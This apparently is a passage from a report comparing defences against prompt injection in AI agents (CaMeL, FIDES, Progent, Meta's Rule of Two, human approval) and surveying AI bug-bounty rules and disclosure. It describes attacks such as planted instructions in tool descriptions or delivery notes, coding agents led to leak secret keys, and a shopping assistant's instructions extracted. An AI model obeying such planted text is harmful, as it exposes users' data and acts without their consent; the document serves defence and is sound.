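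On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES but no label checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks none did. The count fell to zero partly because the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company has to find such fields in its own systems, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed version of FIDES, data that someone forgets to label counts as trusted.

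The next table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding text restores much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o often had trouble using the placeholders. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure from 41 to 68 per cent. Some of the other losses are intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to prevent.

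### Progent: a list of permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that leaves the agent as it is, checks each tool call against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule can let an agent send Slack messages, but only to the user who set the task.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside data. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. Because planted text could influence those proposals, a program that solves logical formulas compares the new rules with the old ones. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the old rules blocked. Otherwise they need approval, as 6 per cent of updates did in tests on AgentDojo.

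Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with little loss of usefulness. In this test, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent therefore measures how well a model wrote the rules, not the strength of the mathematical guarantee. When a careful person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

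Other researchers have found weaknesses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people who write rules by hand make mistakes, and that hostile text may cause an update to loosen the rules. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in tool descriptions, which Progent treats as trusted, and Progent stopped only some of the attacks. This is a risk for companies that connect agents to other people's MCP servers, because whoever runs the server writes the descriptions.

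*INFUSE* (2026) found that neither Progent nor a CaMeL-style control clearly reduced attack success, and that Progent cut usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models. The researchers tested their own adaptations of both controls for command-line agents, and they do not extend the result to other versions. Still, the result suggests that a company cannot expect the published figures for these controls to hold for a different kind of agent.

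| Design | What it tracks or checks | When it decides | Published result on AgentDojo | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The plan, and where each value came from | Plans before reading data; checks policies at each tool call | No successful attacks of the kind it covers | 77% of tasks solved, against 84%; nearly three times the tokens |
| FIDES | Whether data is trusted and who may read it | Before each consequential call | Successful attacks fell from 152 to none | Fewer tasks completed, especially in banking and Slack |
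| Progent | Tool names and the values in each call | Before every tool call | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Extra model calls to write and update rules |

### Does Progent hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most of these figures come from tests with fixed attacks, and many filters once looked strong against those too. But Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated this kind of test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

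| Tasks | Attack success without Progent | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, approved step so that the model writing Progent's rules would permit it. It did not raise the average success rate, but this is only weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The researchers think the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, in which case the low success rate partly reflects a weak attack. They used one manually written template and did not try an automated search or an attack that relied only on calls the rules already allowed.

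The results also depend on the model. Qwen2.5-7B ignored every planted instruction in the office tasks even without a defence, so a third of the average provides no evidence about Progent. A more capable model could carry out more of an attacker's instructions when acting as the agent, but it might also write better rules. The researchers ran the study three times and got similar results, but they used the same eight tasks per category each time, so the repeats don't show what would happen with other tasks or attacks.

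Progent also had greater drawbacks here than in the original tests. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this type of security tool, and they acknowledge that the result is consistent with their approach being stronger than filters but does not prove it.

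### When the attacker is the user

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume that the user's request is honest. That is reasonable for the complaints agent, whose users are employees, but not for the chat window. If a stranger asks to see order 4418, CaMeL's planner can write a valid program to fetch it. Progent's rule-writing model may allow the look-up tool for that order because the task requires it. FIDES detects no untrusted influence because the request came from the user. The company could label everything typed into the public chat as untrusted, but FIDES would then block the address changes and refunds that customers legitimately ask for.

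Only a check on what each user is allowed to do can distinguish the stranger from the customer who placed the order. For a public-facing agent, the login and ownership checks therefore provide most of the protection, and the three designs add a defense against text planted by someone else.

Companies can easily miss this weakness in testing. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) found that tests using simulated customers with no strategy for breaking the rules made customer-service agents look safer than they were. Standard jailbreaks also revealed less of the risk than attacks designed around the company's own policy.

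A company can also check the agent's replies. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked none in 15,000 attacks. The parcel company could use such code to look for order numbers that don't belong to the logged-in customer, but it is safer if the look-up tool never fetches another customer's record.

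### The Rule of Two

Some companies want a simpler rule for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, which can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third property in Meta's rule also covers making changes, so the rule applies to a complaints agent that can issue refunds but cannot send data outside the company.

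One of Meta's examples is a public-facing travel assistant that searches the web and holds its user's private information. To limit the risk, the assistant asks the user to confirm every booking or payment, and it cannot open web addresses it has composed itself. The parcel agent also has all three properties. Its ownership checks and refund cap are a form of validation for customer requests, but a planted delivery note can pass them, so the address change still needs confirmation.

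The rule is easy to apply but crude. It treats an agent that can open one customer's orders the same as one that can open all of them, and Meta says it is no substitute for least privilege. The rule also depends on the quality of the validation, which failed in Meta's own support assistant.

### How reliable is human approval?

People often approve requests without reading them carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

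In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one command shown in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees who handle real refunds may be more careful. Anthropic was also promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. But the drop within sessions is strong evidence of fatigue, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". The classifier is itself a model and misses some attacks, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

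The parcel company should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the employee what will happen. The request should read "Refund $340 to this customer for order 4417, which tracking lists as delivered" rather than "Allow refund tool?", so that the employee can see a reason to object. The approval must also come through a system that customers cannot write to. In Intigriti's research, customers could write to the support console, and it displayed an attacker's invented approval as genuine.

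### Outgoing data and logs

Limits on outgoing data need to cover what the agent sends as well as which services it can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent in a restricted environment can still leak data in an ordinary-looking email if that environment permits email. The email tool has to check the recipient and, ideally, whether that person may read the contents. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar protection for web links, in which software stops an agent from automatically opening any address that is not already publicly indexed. This would block an address the agent had just composed from a customer's record.

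Logs help a company discover an attack and work out what it lost, though they cannot prevent one. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and where it sent data, what the software allowed or blocked, and what changed as a result. A company can then tell a blocked attempt from a completed theft. These logs may contain customers' messages and addresses, so they need protection too.

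When the company finds an attack, it must both stop the agent and cancel its credentials. OpenAI notes that a stopped agent may already have passed a valid token to another service, while cancelling a credential does not stop work in progress.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

Companies use agents because they can handle requests nobody planned for, and the low completion rates for CaMeL and FIDES suggest that strict controls take away much of that ability. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. OpenAI adds that if controls make legitimate work too difficult, employees may turn to tools the company does not supervise.

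Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair. Tests require the protected agent to finish without help but let the unprotected one take any action. In practice, companies often make an unprotected agent get a person's approval before it does anything consequential. The researchers therefore measure TCR@*k*, the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than *k* human approvals. An agent with label checks needs approval only when software cannot establish that an action is safe.

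By this measure, basic label checks reduced approvals on AgentDojo by up to a third, without reducing the share of tasks completed. A version of FIDES that told the planner about the rules cut approvals by up to almost half. That version can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

This is a good reply for companies that would otherwise have a person approve each action, but less so for those that would let the agent act alone, because every approval is an extra step for them. The test also assumes that people approve the right actions, which Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt. Someone who vouches for an email without noticing an instruction planted in it has also approved that instruction.

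How much usefulness the parcel company gives up depends on which agent it restricts. The ownership checks barely limit the public agent, because customers rarely need to see strangers' orders. The complaints agent loses more, because a complaint should often lead to a refund. It could still read the complaints, look up the orders and prepare a list of proposed refunds for an employee to approve. People may examine such a list more carefully than a series of separate requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

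## What do bug-bounty programmes pay for, and what happens to the reports?

Even the parcel company's redesigned agent may contain programming mistakes. A *bug bounty* pays outside researchers to find such mistakes and report them under published rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run bounties that cover their own AI products. They pay for reports of only some kinds of attack, and a paid report does not always lead to a complete fix or a public warning.

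### How a bounty works

Suppose the parcel company opens a bounty for its chat agent. It publishes a *scope*, which lists the systems researchers may test and the flaws the company will pay for. A researcher opens two customer accounts, places an order from each, and finds that the agent will show one account the other's delivery address. Because both accounts belong to the researcher, the test exposes nobody else's data.

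As proof, the researcher sends the company steps that its staff can follow to reproduce the flaw. In *triage*, the staff repeat the steps, check whether somebody has already reported the flaw, and decide whether it is in scope. They rate its severity, which largely determines the payment. Once the company has fixed the flaw, the researcher can usually publish the finding. A *safe harbour* clause promises that the company will not take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

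A researcher who reports a genuine flaw can earn little or nothing. Under its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if its staff can reproduce it. It pays a single reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix.

### Why agents fit badly

Prompt injection reports can be hard to reproduce because an agent may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, whereas a missing ownership check fails the same way every time. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google's staff cannot reproduce a report, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs only about once in a hundred tries. Even a clear video may not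 settle the question, because a small change in the model's training can make a problem disappear and later return.

Duplicates are also hard to identify. With ordinary code, two reports usually describe the same bug if one repair fixes both. But if two people find differently worded attacks on a model, further training might stop one and leave the other working. A company that pays for every wording could pay repeatedly for the same weakness, but if it treats them all as duplicates, researchers have little reason to keep looking.

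Companies sometimes decline to pay for reports of a whole class of attacks while they work on a general fix. Anthropic says in its policy that it will probably close new reports about bypassing the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, as duplicates if a fix already under way will cover them. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* similarly excludes patterns that Microsoft is already trying to address broadly.

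A fix may also be partial. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI excluded model safety problems because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It still offered to pay for problems with model output that had a verifiable effect on the security of a service.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. According to heise's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*, researchers previously needed an invitation to take part.

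The programme covers three kinds of risk from agents:

- An attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time.
- An OpenAI agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- An OpenAI agent does something else that could cause harm. The report must show that the harm is plausible and material.

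The programme also pays for leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and for ways to evade account bans and similar restrictions. Flaws that give users access to data or functions beyond their permissions go to OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and can transfer them, so a researcher who picks the wrong one can still receive the reward.

DIGIT reports that the rules also cover flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that allow unauthorised access to data or actions under someone else's account. But researchers who test MCP must also obey the terms of any other company involved, because OpenAI can't authorise attacks on services its agent connects to, such as a mailbox service.

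OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. Instead, the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Researchers can apply when a campaign opens. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

OpenAI's announcement gives no reward amounts, and press reports conflict. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem submitted with clear steps to mitigate it, while heise gives a range of $250 to $5,500. Readers can check the current amounts on the programme's page on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts it, though OpenAI keeps discretion over each payment. Both reported maximums are far below the $100,000 available in the security programme.

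The programme covers OpenAI's products, which leaves a gap for companies that build their own agents. If the parcel company used an OpenAI model and forgot an ownership check, the mistake would be in its own software. A researcher who found it would probably have to report it to the parcel company, which might have no bounty.

### The 50 per cent threshold

The threshold saves OpenAI's staff a lot of work. If an attack succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, they have a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work within five attempts. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, they would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance.

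An attacker can profit from a success rate far below OpenAI's threshold. If planted text takes over an agent 5 per cent of the time and 1,000 people's agents read it, about 50 of those people become victims. A low rate can also be enough for an attacker who can send one company many messages and needs only one to succeed.

However, the threshold applies to the attack that a researcher submits, and the researcher may have tried hundreds of others first. The success rate across all attempts in the Gray Swan competition was low, but some of the successful attacks might have worked often enough when repeated to meet a 50 per cent threshold.

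OpenAI could accept reports of unreliable attacks and still keep the evidence manageable. For example, it could ask researchers to run an attack 200 times in a test account and submit the logs, and pay them less if the success rate was low. An attack that succeeded 5 per cent of the time would then count as a measured risk. Software can repeat such a test with little effort, so a low success rate need not take up much staff time.

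### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's security bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, but excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which are flaws in its models' behaviour. Anthropic also treats some consequences of an agent's settings as the user's responsibility. For example, if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic does not count the result as a vulnerability.

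For jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers and draws out detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic gives them free access to a protected model for testing. The programme Anthropic announced in 2024 offered up to $15,000, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 the following year.

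Google announced its dedicated AI bounty on October 6, 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google's separate bounty for the Chrome browser pays up to $20,000 for serious security breaches involving Chrome's agent features (VPN Central, *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025*).

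Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect. An injection is critical if it can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, it is normally rated important, one level lower. These ratings are guidelines, and Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical even though it required a click.

The Copilot bounty pays between $250 and $30,000. It does not pay for injections that affect only the attacker, or for system prompt leaks, which Microsoft does not consider vulnerabilities. It covers the consumer version of Copilot, while EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected the workplace version. Microsoft ran a bounty for the workplace version from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. Reports outside a bounty's scope may still earn money under Microsoft's standard award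 policy.

That workplace bounty also excluded badly designed agents that customers had built. The rule makes customers responsible for flaws like those in Tenable's travel agent.

| Company | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private campaigns | Must harm a victim and work at least 50% of the time | Safety: $5,500 or $7,500, depending on the report; security: $100,000 |
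| Anthropic | Separate programme, by application | Security bounty covers infrastructure and code, not model responses | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Google | Out of scope in its 2024 rules | Reward depends on the effect on the victim and the product | $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft | No bounty for harmful content alone | Must affect someone other than the attacker | $8,000 for manipulating a model's response; $30,000 for some other flaws |

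### Should companies pay by harm done?

A thief who steals addresses from the parcel company does its customers as much harm with a planted instruction as with a database flaw. If the bounty pays much less for reports of planted instructions, skilled researchers have a reason to spend their time looking for database flaws instead.

Microsoft rates injections by harm, but the reward also depends on the type of flaw. A critical code injection, which lets an attacker run their own code, can earn $30,000. A critical manipulation of a model's response, the category that includes prompt injection, can earn at most $8,000. If a report fits more than one category, Microsoft pays the highest applicable reward, so a prompt injection that steals data might earn up to $12,000 as information disclosure. The difference between code injection and prompt injection may be reasonable when the first gives control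 of a server shared by many customers and the second reaches only one person's files, but it is harder to justify when both give access to the same records.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in other companies' AI products, bases its payments more directly on what the attacker achieves. It pays $2,500 to $7,500 for getting an application to change data without permission, and $5,000 to $15,000 for getting it to run unauthorised commands. However, it marks prompt injection as not applicable for Gemini in Google Workspace.

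Basing payment on harm can encourage researchers to go further than they should. A researcher who has shown that an agent obeys planted text may feel pressure to make it steal something valuable. Under Anthropic's rules, researchers should do no more than they need to prove a flaw and should avoid other people's data. They can usually follow both rules by using test accounts with invented records, but they may have no way to create such records in a company's internal systems.

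### The case for including jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox say Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to define, and the number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite.

Their point about sessions is fair when someone gets a chatbot to write something offensive, but less convincing when a public-facing agent has access to other people's records. If a stranger gets the parcel agent to reveal a customer's address, the attack harms someone outside the stranger's own session. The company should pay for that report, whether it calls the attack a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection.

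Other programmes have found ways to price jailbreaks despite the problem of duplicates. Anthropic pays only for new universal jailbreaks and grades the answers they produce for detail and accuracy. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safety rules, and $100 for extracting a system prompt where it accepts such reports. Companies also pay for prompt injections, even though the number of possible ones may be infinite too.

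Companies have good reason to reject many jailbreak reports. OpenAI will not pay for results such as rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Anyone can produce these in large numbers, and sorting through them would take time from more serious reports. Companies can avoid this work by excluding only jailbreaks without a harmful result, since a blanket exclusion also discards reports about other people's data. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks cause real harm, and say that Google planned to fund selected researchers to study them.

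### Paid reports without public warnings

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and researchers from Johns Hopkins University found similar flaws in three coding agents that work inside GitHub, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself. The agents read text that outsiders could submit to a code project, and they had powerful tools and secret access keys in the same environment. An attacker could plant text that made the agents disclose those keys.

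All three companies confirmed the findings and paid, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | Reward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | Added a warning to the documentation and blocked one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
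| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | $500 | Called the problem a known architectural limitation |

Guan told The Register that none of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). The companies did not answer Lyons' questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* later repeated the claim but is not separate evidence.

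Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version. Those users would not get a later fix automatically, and without an advisory they might never learn that they needed it. Many companies also scan their software for flaws listed in the CVE catalogue, and these scans miss any flaw that nobody has listed.

Anthropic's documentation now warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions. This helps anyone installing the tool, but a company that installed it months earlier has little reason to reread the documentation.

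The $100 reward was low for a flaw that Anthropic had rated critical, at 9.4 out of 10. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays the same amount for reports that lead to a change in documentation. If it applied a similar rule when it paid in November 2025, it based the payment more on the kind of fix it chose than on the harm that Guan had demonstrated.

The fixes were also partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's extra instructions left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic had blocked one tool when it could have allowed only the tools needed for a code review. Guan expects a modified attack to work on Anthropic's agent, but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

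GitHub has since said that it generally rejects reports of prompt injections in content that somebody deliberately gives to an AI system, according to a May 2026 article in The New Stack. Eligibility appears to depend on whether an attacker gets past a security barrier that GitHub controls. Guan's attack bypassed three of GitHub's own protections, so a similar report might still qualify.

### When an agent flaw gets a CVE

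The Next Web attributes the missing advisories partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. This cannot be the whole explanation, because vendors can list such flaws in the CVE catalogue if they choose to. The same article mentions three CVEs for an Anthropic MCP server, and Microsoft assigned CVEs to EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

Microsoft fixed both Copilot flaws on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything. They could still learn from the CVEs that their data had been at risk. Users of the three coding agents needed a warning more, because some had to update or reconfigure their projects.

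Anthropic's later practice has varied. In May, Lyons (2026) reported in *Even Claude agrees* that Anthropic had fixed a way around Claude Code's network restrictions without issuing a CVE or advisory specific to that product. Guan, who found the bypass, said this was the second such case in five months. By August, Anthropic had released several patches and assigned a CVE for another prompt-injection flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

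Hacktron's route to OpenAI's code began with a flaw in Discourse's forum software, which rootxharsh and colleagues reported on July 25, 2026. Discourse had a fix by July 27 and published an advisory the next day, with instructions for people who run the software themselves. The repair and the warning were easier to write because the flaw was in conventional code.

### A shopping assistant that stayed unfixed

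Many agents belong to companies that do not make AI models. On March 12, 2026, the security company Rein Security found a chain of flaws in a large retailer's AI shopping assistant, and it reported them the next day. Rein Security published its findings on July 16, 125 days after the report and after a 90-day disclosure window, and said the retailer had still not fixed the flaws (SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*).

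The assistant could fetch outside websites to compare products. The retailer filtered messages in the main chat to keep them about shopping, but applied weaker checks to the app's search field. Rein says its researchers obtained internal instructions and information about the agent's tools, and could run code in the systems behind it. They used the same public app as any shopper. Rein says they did not change any production systems or open any other user's data.

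Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so shoppers cannot tell whether the warning applies to them. Other researchers cannot check whether the flaws were as serious as Rein says or whether the retailer has fixed them. A 90-day window also puts less pressure on a company if the public never learns its name.

### Permission to publish and protection from lawsuits

Companies ask for time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. Google rewards only researchers who give it that time, but Brown and Jaycox add that "we buy bugs, not silence". In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI aimed to give permission to publish within 90 days.

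Anthropic is stricter about jailbreaks. Participants in its model safety programme may not publish one without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The rule is sensible for a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for biological weapons, because the same method might work on another company's model. But outsiders must then depend on Anthropic to tell them what researchers found.

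Safe harbour clauses give researchers some legal protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but reserves the right to judge whether the researcher acted in good faith. OpenAI's 2024 rules extended safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although OpenAI did not pay for that research.

One company's promise does not bind another company or a public prosecutor. This is a particular problem with agents because a single test can involve several companies' systems. Anthropic also forbids researchers from phishing its employees or attacking other people's accounts. Emailing planted instructions to an employee's assistant could break both rules, so a researcher would need to send the email to their own account.

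Hacktron's case shows that a company can pay a reward without approving of every step the researchers took. OpenAI paid $6,500 on September 1, 2026, but said its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum. The reward was for the flaw on OpenAI's side and did not cover "the actions against Discourse". Other researchers who start outside the scope cannot count on the same treatment.

The reward was small compared with the programme's $100,000 maximum, even though the route led to OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI explained that it was paying for only one of the flaws in the chain, which accounts for part of the difference. But judging flaws separately has a weakness, because an attacker benefits from the whole chain.

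### Counting reports and counting fixes

Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI in the first year after it began rewarding them, and paid over $50,000. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a similar rate to Google's bounties as a whole. By October 2025, the total paid for reports about AI products had passed $430,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Small events for invited researchers can be much more productive. According to VPN Central, Google received more than 70 reports at a 2025 AI event in Tokyo and paid over $400,000 in rewards. That is roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year of the open programme. Google chose the participants and the targets, so the comparison does not show that higher rewards alone would produce better reports.

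When heise wrote about OpenAI's bug bounties, the security programme had handled 416 cases, with an average reward of about $590, and the new safety programme had rewarded two cases. The $590 average suggests that most accepted flaws are minor and that the advertised maximum rewards are rarely paid. The security programme also covers ordinary software, so the average does not show how much of the money went to flaws in agents.

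A rise in reports can mean that more people are looking or have better tools. SecurityWeek reports that AI has led to a surge in vulnerability reports, and that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in widely used software, temporarily stopped accepting new reports. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical, and researchers must validate every flaw themselves.

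Repairs can also lag far behind reports. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software, many of them found by its Claude models, and knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent. Maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. These flaws are in conventional software, where a repair is usually easier to define than it is for an agent, but a growing backlog of reports would put similar pressure on the people who maintain agents.

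Bounties have led to useful repairs. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaw that Hacktron reported, and some of Google's product teams changed their systems after reports. To show that agents are becoming safer, a company would also need to record how much effort researchers spent and how often they failed. Anthropic kept such records when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers. For an agent with access to customer records, a company could give equally skilled researchers the same time before and after a repair, and compare what they reach.
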